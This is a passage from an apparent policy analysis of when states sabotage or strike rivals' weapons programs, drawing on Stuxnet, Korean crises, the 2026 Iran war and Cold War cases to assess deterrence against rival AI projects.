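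The sabotage may still have been worth its cost. Slayton estimates that Iran valued having its nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, and that the attackers valued stopping it at about the same. If the operation cost $300 million, a delay of 11 days would repay it at that valuation, and a delay of three months would be worth $2.5 billion. Even a skeptic's figures make the sabotage look like a bargain, unless Barzashka is right that it delayed nothing. But the $10 billion is a rough guess at how much the program mattered to the governments, and Slayton doubts that leaders gave much thought to costs.

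Few states could have done the same. The attackers needed skilled programmers, spare centrifuges, national laboratories and people with access to the plant. A country that merely felt threatened by Iran, such as Bahrain, could not have provided most of these. The political scientist Jon Lindsay used the case to argue in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Many writers had expected the opposite, because hackers need no army and can hide who they are. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, so we may learn little from it about the cost of more ordinary cyberattacks. It is still a fair guide to attacks that try to break closely guarded machinery.

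### Why Washington shared the cost

American officials brought Israel in because they needed its skills and intelligence and wanted to stop it from bombing Iran. Several of them told Sanger that Israel would hold back only if it believed the sabotage was working, and that it would believe this only if it took part in every aspect of the program. The results of Olympic Games had to stay secret, so the United States could not point to them, as it could with a public embargo, and had to share the operation itself to reassure Israel.

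A war between Israel and Iran would have been expensive for the United States. Classified war games during Obama's presidency found that it would be unable to stay out, according to The New York Times. Suppose slowing Iran's program was worth 20 to the United States, the American share of the sabotage cost 40, and joining a war would cost 80. The United States would not pay 40 for the delay alone. But if the sabotage also cut the chance of such a war from 50% to 10%, it would save the United States an expected 32. The total benefit would then be 52, so paying 40 would make sense.

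In joint-product terms, avoiding a war gave the United States a private gain on top of the public one. Countries near Iran shared part of this gain, because they would also have escaped some of the fighting. But Americans would have borne the American share of the war, so avoiding that share did not benefit free riders.

Israel could not destroy Iran's program alone, but it could start a war that the United States would have to finish. This gave it influence over how the United States spent its money. Its threat was easy to believe because it had already bombed Iraq and, in 2007, Syria. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a large ally's threat to stop contributing was weak, since it would hurt itself most, whereas Israel threatened to do more. Another American ally could influence American spending against a Chinese AI project in the same way only if it were able and willing to start such a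 fight.

The sabotage did not end Israel's interest in a strike. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli defense minister, writes that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu nearly ordered one three times under Obama and came closest in 2012, two years after the worm reportedly damaged the centrifuges. Israel attacked in 2025. In between, sanctions tightened and Iran signed a nuclear agreement in 2015, so nobody can say how much of the delay was due to Olympic Games.

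### What secrecy saved and what it gave up

Secrecy at first protected the attackers from retaliation. Until 2010 the Iranians blamed bad parts or their own engineers, so they had nobody to retaliate against. Even after the worm became public, Iran's government first denied the damage and then played it down, which made it easier not to respond. As of June 2012, Sanger had found "scant evidence" that Iran had begun to strike back. Iran answered the open strikes of 2025 with missiles.

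The sabotage probably saved less than it seemed to in 2012. Iran later launched cyberattacks on American banks and on Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and the Cato Institute treats these as a response to Stuxnet. If so, the sabotage also led to harm in Saudi Arabia, which had no reported part in it. But sanctions, which were cutting Iran's oil exports in the same period, would have been another motive. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defense policy, advises skepticism toward claims that such operations do or don't provoke retaliation, because cause and effect are hard to determine. The worm also affected bystanders when it escaped, infecting more than 100,000 computers around the world, according to two West Point scholars whom the Cato Institute cites.

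A government that hides its enforcement also can't take credit for it. Obama publicly attributed the 2015 agreement to diplomacy and sanctions, although many of his aides believed sabotage had helped persuade Iran. He kept quiet partly because he worried that admitting to cyberattacks would help other countries and terrorists justify their own. Leaks gave him some credit anyway when Sanger's article appeared five months before the 2012 presidential election. Still, a leader who mainly wanted to win votes would choose an open strike, or at least one he could announce afterwards.

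Saudi Arabia and much of Europe also gained if Iran's program slowed down, but the United States could not ask them to contribute without telling them about the sabotage. Snidal's coercive leader, which makes others pay their share, has to act openly. Dutch intelligence also took part, according to a claim on Law in Action, a blog that reprints press articles. If that is true, a third country did contribute, though it gave access rather than money and only a few people would have known. Secrecy seems to rule out a broad coalition but leave room for one or two partners with something special to offer.

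Secrecy also limits how much damage the attacker can do. An engineer may blame bad luck when ten centrifuges fail, but not when all of them fail on the same afternoon. The Institute for Science and International Security thought that Stuxnet had failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge, but "may have succeeded, at least for a while" if it was meant to break some of them unnoticed. Aanonsen summarizes a more general argument by the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer, who thinks that cyberattackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. Maschmeyer later added secrecy to the list. A state that needs to stop a project completely within weeks may therefore have to give up secrecy.

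### A delay that has to be bought again

American sabotage of Iran's program began under President Clinton and grew over the next 15 years. In 2006 power supplies for Iran's centrifuges blew up because the United States had tampered with them before delivery. The Stuxnet worm followed. Assassins, whom most observers believe worked for Israel, killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, publicly condemned the killings. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged thousands of centrifuges, more than the worm had. Most observers again blamed Israel, and Iran responded by restricting inspectors' access. Lindsay has since come to see Stuxnet as one part of about two decades of covert campaigns, according to the Hertie School, a university in Berlin where he spoke.

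The delay was probably hard to renew because each new operation tended to give up some of the secrecy that had made the first one safe. After 2010 Iran knew what to look for, and later attacks used explosives, which are harder to mistake for an accident. Money was probably not the obstacle. If each operation cost $300 million and delayed Iran by three months, a ten-year delay would take 40 operations and $12 billion. On Slayton's valuation, those ten years would be worth $100 billion.

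Obama wanted the delay partly to give sanctions and diplomacy time to work. In the 2015 agreement, Iran gave up much of its nuclear infrastructure and shipped out 98% of its nuclear fuel, which sabotage had not come close to achieving. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran's enrichment later led to the open strikes of 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) likewise asks how a world that relies on threats to sabotage AI projects could move to an agreement with inspections.

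## Threatened states that opposed strikes: South Korea and the Gulf monarchies

Israel pressed for attacks on the nuclear programs it feared. South Korea and the Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf also had hostile neighbors with nuclear programs, but at the decisive moments they argued against attacking. Their cases are the strongest evidence that a greater threat does not always make a state more willing to attack. The states nearest a threat are often also the easiest to retaliate against.

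### Seoul in 1994 and 2017

In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded reactor fuel at Yongbyon containing enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb the site. William Perry, then defense secretary, and Ashton Carter, one of his officials, wrote in The Washington Post in 2002 that they had been highly confident of destroying it without spreading radiation, but had worried about the war that might follow.

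Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* (1997) reports that in May 1994 military leaders told President Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, dead and wounded, in the first 90 days of a war in Korea. It also reports that General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces there, thought that up to a million people might die, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans, and that the damage and lost business would exceed $1 trillion. Perry and Carter later gave a lower estimate of thousands of American and tens of thousands of South Korean soldiers killed.

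All three estimates assume a full-scale war, which a strike on Yongbyon might not have caused. But even a 30% chance of the war described to Clinton would have meant an expected 147,000 South Korean and about 16,000 American military casualties, not counting civilians. Seoul, a city of about ten million, lies about 50 kilometers from the border. That March, a North Korean negotiator had warned that Seoul would become a "sea of fire".

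South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said he told Clinton that he would not send a single soldier to a war that began with an American strike. That account rests largely on his own memory, and he had reason to claim credit for preventing a war. Still, he was not sympathetic to the North, and the year before he had complained that Washington was offering it too much. The crisis eased when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and in October North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor, so nobody learned whether Clinton would have overruled Seoul. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, which supporters of a strike can fairly count against the decision to wait.

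The disagreement returned in 2017, when North Korea tested missiles that might reach American cities and President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said in August that nobody could take military action on the peninsula without his country's consent. In October the US Congressional Research Service cited estimates that 30,000 to 300,000 people would die in the first days of a war, even if North Korea used no nuclear weapons. Senator Lindsey Graham had already described Trump's view that if thousands died, they would die "over there".

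North Korea's new missiles increased the danger to the United States far more than the danger to South Korea, which had lived within range of North Korean artillery for decades. The United States therefore had more to gain from a strike than before, while South Korea still had the most to lose from North Korean retaliation. A country's exposure to a weapons project should be measured by how much the project adds to the danger, which may be little for a neighbor that is already threatened.

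### The Gulf monarchies change their advice

The Gulf rulers once wanted the United States to attack Iran. According to American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a Saudi envoy reminded the Americans in 2008 that King Abdullah had often urged them to "cut off the head of the snake". Bahrain's king told an American general in 2009 that letting Iran's nuclear program continue was more dangerous than stopping it. However, the Saudi foreign minister preferred tougher sanctions, and none of these rulers offered to lead an attack. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, complained to the French in 2010 that the Saudis wanted to "fight the Iranians to the last American".

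By the 2020s their public advice had reversed. In 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran, which denied it, and the United States did not strike back. The attack showed the Saudis that their oil industry was vulnerable and that American protection had limits. In 2023 Saudi Arabia restored diplomatic relations with Iran. When Israel bombed Iranian military sites in October 2024, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Qatar condemned the attack, according to Khaleej Times' *Calls for de-escalation* (2024).

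In January 2026, as American forces gathered in the region, Gulf governments warned Washington against a war. The Express Tribune's *US ignites Iran war, but Gulf Arab states pay the price* (2026) reports that they also assured Tehran that the United States could not use their territory or airspace for one. The old cables show that rulers said one thing in public and another in private in 2008, and they could have done the same in 2026. But the two positions are consistent if the rulers always wanted somebody to stop Iran and never wanted Iran to retaliate against them. By 2026 Iran's drones and missiles had improved, and the Gulf economies depended more on airlines and on tourists and foreign workers, who leave when a country is attacked.

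### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, during talks about its nuclear program, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and all six Gulf monarchies, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire took hold in April, but the US Navy soon blockaded Iranian ports. The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reports that Washington lifted the blockade on June 18 under an interim deal. The two sides soon resumed strikes, then agreed to stop at the end of the month, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). That truce collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked three merchant ships, and the United States restored its blockade. By August, two major diplomatic efforts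 had failed to produce a lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). Attacks resumed in September, and in October the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began a wave of strikes on Saudi Arabia. According to CBS News' *Live Updates*, there was still no deal on December 4. Iran refused to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions, the blockade had turned back 163 vessels, and oil cost over 30% more than before the war.

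### What the war cost the United States

| Estimate of the American cost | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, May | $29 billion | Military operations, without repairs to bases |
| Brown University's tracker, first 108 days | $113.3 billion | Personnel, ships and related costs |
| Moody's Analytics, June | $132 billion | Military spending, dearer fuel and goods, and higher interest rates |
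| Pentagon, November | $48.3 billion | Military spending |
| Linda Bilmes, budget expert at Harvard | Over $1 trillion | Military costs, repairs, benefits for troops, and larger defense budgets for years |

*U.S. costs from Iran war were estimated at $113.3 billion* (Chomsky) includes the tracker's figure and an early Pentagon report that the first six days cost $11.3 billion and later days would cost about $1 billion each. Adding 102 days at that rate to the first six gives exactly $113.3 billion. So the estimate seems to be based on the early rate continuing, although the main bombing stopped after about 40 days. It is probably too high as a measure of military spending alone.

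The Pentagon's figures are probably too low. Bilmes objects that the Pentagon values missiles at what they cost to make years ago (Munis 2026, *The Pentagon said Iran War costs $29 billion*). A Tomahawk cruise missile cost $1 million to $2 million then, and a new one costs $3 million to $6 million. The United States fired more than 1,000 of them, so at these prices replacing the Tomahawks alone would add at least $1 billion to the Pentagon's figures, and perhaps several times that.

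Some of Bilmes's own numbers are harder to accept. Munis reports her estimate that repairing 228 damaged structures at American bases would cost $200 billion to $300 billion, or roughly $1 billion per structure. Other estimates in October, for a longer list of damaged structures, ranged from $5 billion to $15 billion. Much of her trillion-dollar estimate also comes from a forecast that the war will lead Congress to spend an extra $50 billion to $100 billion a year on defense for a decade. Congress may do so, but it would make that choice after the war, and a president deciding whether to attack could hardly have included it in the expected cost.

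### What it cost everybody else

The United States and Israel started the war, but other countries bore much of the cost. Boot, in *Was It Worth It?*, cites an estimate of $58 billion in damage to the Gulf states by June. That is about 2.5% of their annual output, compared with Moody's figure of around 0.4% for the United States. The Gulf figure counts only damage, so it leaves out losses from the roughly 40,000 flights airlines had cancelled by the second week and from Gulf oil that could not be exported.

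Iran suffered most. Boot puts its dead at more than 3,375 and cites estimates that rebuilding will cost $300 billion. Iranian attacks had killed 26 people in Israel by then, and 13 American soldiers had died, rising to 23 by late October. In Lebanon, where Israel fought Iran's ally Hezbollah, Boot counts at least 2,000 dead and Chomsky about 3,700. Most of these estimates date from June, when the war seemed to be over, so they leave out the fighting since July.

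The war hurt countries that took no part in the fighting by raising the price of oil, which passed $120 a barrel in March. Munis reports that Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the Philippines introduced four-day working weeks to save energy. She also cites an estimate by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a research group, that the war reduced world output by about 0.6%. That would be roughly $700 billion, several times Moody's estimate of American losses.

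The states that acted passed much of the harm on to others who had not agreed to it. This pattern is hard to explain with the theory of public goods, where Olson worried that free riding would leave nobody willing to act. Suppose that state A gains 110 from stopping a project and loses 60, while the other states together gain 40 and lose 120 through retaliation and higher prices. A attacks because it gains 50 overall, although the whole group loses 30. When an enforcer can leave others to absorb the retaliation, there may be too much enforcement as well as too little.

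### Allies that refused their bases

European governments had less to fear from Iran than the Gulf monarchies did, and they too tried to stay out of the first strikes. Spain refused to let American aircraft attack Iran from the bases the two countries share, and later closed its airspace to aircraft taking part in the war. Britain offered its bases only for what Prime Minister Keir Starmer called "defensive" strikes.

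Fear of retaliation was one of several reasons. European leaders also doubted that the war was legal and knew that many of their voters opposed it. But the fear was reasonable. In early March a drone damaged a runway at the British air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus, and Iran warned that it would treat even defensive European involvement as an act of war. In October, after intelligence about a possible Iranian drone attack, the United States moved twelve B-1 bombers out of an air base in England. By November a senior Iranian official was threatening American bases in Europe if the United States launched new attacks from them.

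These refusals inconvenienced the United States but did not prevent the war. An enforcer with aircraft carriers and long-range bombers does not need any particular base. Similar refusals would be much more of an obstacle to a weaker enforcer, or to one that needed a specific airfield close to the target.

### Joining in after being hit

Some Gulf monarchies eventually attacked Iran themselves. *Saudi Arabia launched covert attacks on Iran as regional war widened*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, cites Western and Iranian officials who said the Saudi air force struck Iran several times in late March. The Saudi government would not confirm this. i24NEWS's *UAE secretly carried out strikes on Iran's Lavan Island oil refinery* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the United Arab Emirates hit the refinery in early April. The Jerusalem Post's *Bahrain, Kuwait secretly sent fighter jets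 to strike Iran this month* reports that the two countries sent aircraft against Iranian drone and missile sites in July. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, but several people on different sides described the Saudi strikes.

A threat of retaliation deters a state only while that state can still avoid the retaliation. Before the war, a Gulf monarchy could hope that neutrality would spare it. Then Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the Emirates, far more than at Israel, which had started the war. Unnamed Gulf officials quoted in *UAE has been launching secret attacks on Iran amid US-Israeli war* (Hernandez, 2026) said that Iran's attacks caused a "fundamental shift" in how the Emirates saw Iran.

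A state should join an attack if

$$sE > (q_1 - q_0)R + K$$

Here E is what the state stands to lose if nobody stops the danger, and s is how much its help raises the chance of stopping it. R is the harm from retaliation, which has probability q₁ if the state joins and q₀ if it stays out. K is the direct burden of taking part. Suppose E is 60, s is 30%, R is 80 and K is 5. The expected benefit of joining is sE = 18. Before the war, the state might expect a 60% chance of retaliation if it joins and 10% if it stays neutral. Joining would then add 40 + 5 to its expected harm, so it stays out. Once missiles are already falling, the chances might be 90% and 80%. Joining then adds only 8 + 5, so the state attacks.

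The timing fits this only in part. Iran struck Bahrain on the first day of the war, but Bahrain apparently did not strike back for more than four months. The Gulf states also kept their attacks on Iran secret, which suggests they still feared it. Saudi Arabia openly acknowledged bombing targets in Iraq alongside the United States in July and called it self-defense (Borbon, 2026, *Saudi Arabia says it does not seek escalation*). It may have been more open about Iraq because the militias there could do it less harm than Iran could.

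There is also little sign that the Gulf states were fighting to stop Iran's nuclear program. The targets reporters have identified are a refinery and launch sites. The Saudis told Iran about their strikes, threatened more, and reached an informal understanding with it about a week before the general ceasefire. LatestLY's *Saudi Arabia Launched Covert Attacks on Iran as Regional War Widened* cites a Reuters count in which attacks on the kingdom fell from more than 105 in the last week of March to just over 25 in the first six days of April. American and Israeli bombing of Iranian launchers may also have contributed to the fall, and the Saudis reported another 47 drones and missiles on April 7 and 8. Still, Saudi Arabia seems to have used force mainly to get out of the war.

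Some people in the Gulf did want the Americans to keep fighting. Ebtesam Al-Ketbi, who heads a research center in the Emirates, told Reuters in March that her country did not want the war, but that leaving before victory would be like "abandoning an injured lion". These views are consistent, because she would have preferred no war but thought a finished one was better than one that left an angry Iran next door.

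In November 2010, North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. In his memoir *Duty* (2014), Robert Gates recalls that Washington thought South Korea's first plans for retaliation were disproportionately aggressive, and that American officials spent days calming Seoul down. For those few days, South Korea was more willing than the United States to risk a war, even though it would have suffered most in one.

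### Exposure to a project and exposure to reprisal

Explaining these cases requires considering a state's exposure to reprisal, meaning what it would lose if somebody attacked the project and the target hit back, as well as its exposure to the project itself. Neighbors of the target are often highly exposed to both, and a state tends to act when its exposure to the project is large compared with its exposure to reprisal. Israel had little to fear from Iraq's response in 1981, but Seoul had a great deal to fear from North Korea's. Israel did accept heavy retaliation from Iran in 2025 and 2026, but few threatened states are as well protected.

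The distinction between being threatened by a project and being exposed to reprisal for stopping it matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Distance may do little to protect a country from an AI system, but the drones, short-range missiles and trade restrictions that a target would use in reprisal still do the most harm to its neighbors and partners. A country far from the target could therefore be nearly as threatened by the project as the target's neighbors are, but much less exposed to reprisal.

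| State, if China made an AI bid | Exposure to reprisal | Probable attitude to an open attack on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Extreme. China could blockade or invade it | Against, despite having the most to fear from the bid |
| South Korea | Very high. It is close, hosts American troops and depends on trade with China | Against, as in 1994 and 2017 |
| Japan | High. It hosts the largest American force abroad | Reluctant, and likely to restrict the use of its bases |
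| Australia | Moderate. It is far away but sells much of its ore to China | Divided |
| United States | High in the worst case, since China has nuclear weapons, but its territory is distant | The most likely attacker, if anyone is |

China has already punished South Korea for much less than hosting an attack. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defense system aimed at North Korea, China stopped group tours there and closed many of the Korean company Lotte's stores in China. The Hyundai Research Institute, in Seoul, estimated the loss at about $7.5 billion in 2017. A South Korean government might accept quiet limits on chip sales, for which several countries would share the blame, and still refuse to host an attack. The Saudi foreign minister similarly preferred sanctions in 2008. Neighbors might also tolerate covert sabotage more easily, as long as the target did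 not know whom to blame.

If the United States made the bid, it would more likely retaliate by withdrawing protection, trade and access to AI models. Canada and Mexico send most of their exports to the United States, and Japan and South Korea rely on it for defense, so these countries could suffer severely even without a missile strike. A coalition against an American project would most easily recruit states with little to lose from American displeasure, such as Russia, but most of them would bring few chips or customers.

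Iran's experience also suggests how a target might keep its neighbors out of an attack. The Gulf governments had promised to stay neutral and Iran attacked them anyway, which removed the benefit of neutrality. A more careful target would spare every state that refused to help the attackers. China might promise to leave Japan alone if Tokyo closed its bases to them, which would give Japan a strong reason to do so. China would find that promise hard to keep, though, if American aircraft based in Japan joined the attack without Tokyo's permission.

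An enforcer might draw a more cynical lesson, that it can attack without its allies' consent and let the target's retaliation bring them in. Many in the Gulf believe that Trump did roughly this, though nobody has shown that he planned it. The experience left the allies looking for other protectors. According to The Irish Times, they had lost faith in the American guarantee by late June. In August, Saudi Arabia signed a defense pact with Pakistan and Turkey. AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a roundup of press reports, adds that Iran has since threatened American-owned data centers in the Middle East, so hosting American AI is also beginning to expose states to reprisal.

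## Whether one state could stop an equal's AI project

Israel needed one night to destroy Syria's reactor, but neither the United States nor China could expect to stop the other's AI project so easily. All four explanations of which states would try to stop a rival's project assume that some state could succeed. A state about as strong as its attacker can repair the damage and retaliate. The closest precedent is probably the Allied attacks on the heavy water plant in Norway, but the Allies were already at war with Germany and had little new retaliation to fear.

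A state should attack a rival's project if

$$pV > C + qR$$

Suppose each month of delay is worth 10 and a successful attack buys 12 months, so the value of the delay, V, is 120. If the chance that the attack works, p, is 70%, the expected benefit, pV, is 84. If the direct cost, C, is 20 and there is a 25% chance, q, of retaliation that would do harm, R, of 100, the expected loss, C + qR, is 45. The expected benefit is larger, so the state should attack.

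A year later the project is running again, and the case for attacking is weaker because the target has spread out and guarded its computers. Suppose p is now 40% and success would delay the project by only six months, for an expected benefit of 24. If the direct cost has risen to 40 and the chance of retaliation to 50%, the expected cost is 90, so the state should not attack again.

Nuclear weapons change the result more than any other factor. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 10,000, the first attack makes sense only if its chance of starting one is below 0.64%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to know whether it is below 0.64%.

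### The claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original MAIM paper, argues that p is high and gives several reasons. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take time and money away from research, so a well-defended developer would also be slower.

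MAIM's proponents compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear program rather than with the Cold War standoff, in which each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has a decisive weapon, so the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

The comparison with Iran supports the claim that states try to stop rivals' projects, but it weakens the claim that they would try to stop a peer's, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not bomb American cities.

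### Seeing how far a rival has got

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a government may not know when to attack. It might miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or mistake ordinary work for such an advance and sabotage it for nothing. False alarms make attacking less worthwhile. If only half the alarms were real, the expected benefit of an attack would fall from 84 to 42, below the expected cost of 45.

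Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, whose inspections would let rivals see more of each other's AI projects. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a policy, but until inspections exist, it doesn't help a government decide when to attack.

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, is more optimistic about spying. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he doubts that American companies can hide their technical progress from Chinese intelligence. Interpreting that progress is harder, since spies can't report what an unprecedented technology will do. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Beijing could therefore know a great deal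 about an American project and still not think it worth attacking.

### Unclear red lines

AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step would give China a clear reason to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. They answer that it would take months or years in most projections, and that inspections could support earlier lines if recursion proved too late a point to respond.

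They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated, without giving a threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But rivals gain little from blacking out the United States in peacetime, while a state close to superintelligence would gain a great deal by continuing its project, so vague threats should deter it less.

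A gradual approach may suit AI better. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with mild interference, which shows the rival that it has gone too far and leaves time to negotiate. But each mild step also gives the rival a reason to improve its defenses.

### Dispersed and protected computing

Barnett and Scher conclude that a world of sabotage threats is stable only while rivals can see and damage one another's projects. Frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects fairly easy to monitor and sabotage today. That could change if developers learned to train across many small sites. Security at the projects would also have to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments.

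AI developers' security is weak now, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect them to improve it as the stakes rise, perhaps by using AI systems to find and fix flaws. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task.) The paper adds that states with strong hackers have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage, even in wartime. If covert sabotage stopped working, a frightened government would have to choose between missile strikes and doing nothing, a much more dangerous choice than the one Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind.

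Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. A state that did so anyway would have less money for research and would give other states evidence of its intentions, but that evidence would not make the protected project easier to stop.

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank that often advises the US military, recommend nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry and want a more resilient AI sector, so that attackers have less to gain. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both sides want to prevent a war, but following RAND's advice would lower p for every possible enforcer, including one with a good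 reason to fear the project.

### What survives the damage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could permanently halt AI, because better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one data center. An attack could slow the most advanced projects for a while, but developers would eventually be able to reach the same level with smaller data centers.

Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given task falls by two-thirds each year. A project that lost two-thirds of its chips could therefore do after a year what it used to do with all of them. Its rivals would have advanced in the meantime, so the attack would still have set it back a year.

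Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection to MAIM in their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state gains little by giving in to a threat of sabotage, because it loses its program either way. If the project has even a 30% chance of surviving the attacks, the state might as well continue it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would push that state toward less risky methods and force it to spend on defense. They also doubt that any state would continue at all costs. Giving in is less bad than being sabotaged, because a state that stops voluntarily keeps its data centers for other work and can ask its rival to stop as well.

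### Escalation between nuclear powers

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defense. They expect governments to accept this view eventually, since keeping the peace through the threat of mutual destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. But the target's government would decide how to respond to sabotage, and it might never accept that view.

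Delaney gives two reasons why China might hold back. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and AI data centers are so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that Washington might see an attack on them as the start of a larger war. He thinks attacks would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. The Gulf monarchies made a similar calculation after Iran had attacked them.

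Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why a nuclear-armed state might attack an equal's AI project despite the risk of war. Both sides would want to avoid a nuclear war, so the attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war. It might prefer that risk to permanently losing its security.

The strength of this argument depends on what the delay achieves. A government that thinks foreign domination would be as bad as a nuclear war should attack only if doing so lowers the chance of domination by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. A delay of a year might hardly lower the chance of domination unless the attacker used the year to catch up or to negotiate a halt.

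Misunderstanding adds to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that fires missiles at a data center because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system there. They add that a threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival believes it. But they also think that racing without deterrence could lead to nuclear war, and they don't claim to know whether deterrence or racing without it is riskier.

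### Washington and the Chinese bomb, 1963–64

Under President Kennedy, the United States studied how to stop China, a large rival, from getting nuclear weapons. In January 1963, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that China's nuclear program and Cuba were the president's two main concerns. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that the administration began a huge intelligence effort. The National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents, adds that Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations. American officials also discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials.

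Washington also sought help from its main enemy, the Soviet Union. According to Origins, a history magazine, Kennedy had Bundy and a close family member ask the Soviet ambassador whether Moscow would tolerate it if American bombers destroyed the Chinese sites. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to explore possible "action" with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant military action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

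State Department planners concluded that a Chinese bomb would change little. Their study found that "present policies require no change", because even long-range Chinese missiles would leave the United States far stronger (The Diplomat, 2017). According to the National Security Archive, a department study of October 1963 described the bomb's direct military value to China as deterring attacks on its own territory. In April 1964 the planners judged that an attack would at best put China's nuclear plants out of use for a few years, and that this did not justify high military risks.

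In September 1964, President Johnson's top advisers provisionally ruled out a preemptive strike on China's nuclear program, according to the National Security Archive. It is unclear whether Secretary of State Dean Rusk later discussed the subject seriously with the Soviet ambassador. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

Allen Whiting, a State Department analyst, came close to the date of China's nuclear test with his prediction of October 1. But American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, and the debris showed that China had used uranium. An attack on the site where they thought China was making plutonium might have left the bomb intact.

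The plan failed mainly because officials thought the delay was worth too little, which makes the case a limited guide to AI. The planners expected the bomb to protect China, not to let it dominate the United States. A government that feared lasting domination would value delay much more. But officials might again decide that their existing deterrent was good enough, as the planners did in 1963.

### Moscow's soundings in 1969

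Five years later the Soviet Union and China were close to war. Their troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. On August 18, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. That month the head of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had sounded out other communist governments about a strike.

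Washington gave no encouragement. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that Nixon had told his advisers it would be against American interests to let China be smashed. In September a senior State Department official said publicly that a major Sino-Soviet war would deeply concern the United States. The Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport on September 11, and border talks began in October.

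By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had some weapons that might have reached Soviet cities, so q and R were much higher than for Kennedy. The Soviet Union also risked driving China toward the United States, which happened anyway within three years.

Historians still disagree about whether Moscow seriously meant to attack or was trying to frighten China into talks. If it was a bluff, supporters of MAIM could fairly point out that it worked, but the talks were about the border, and China kept its nuclear weapons.

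In both cases the stronger state sought the consent of the only other superpower before acting, and didn't get it. If the United States and China were in a dispute over AI, neither would have a third superpower to ask. China in the 1960s was also much weaker than the state that was thinking of attacking it, so an equal would have been a harder target.

### Data centers hit in the Gulf in 2026
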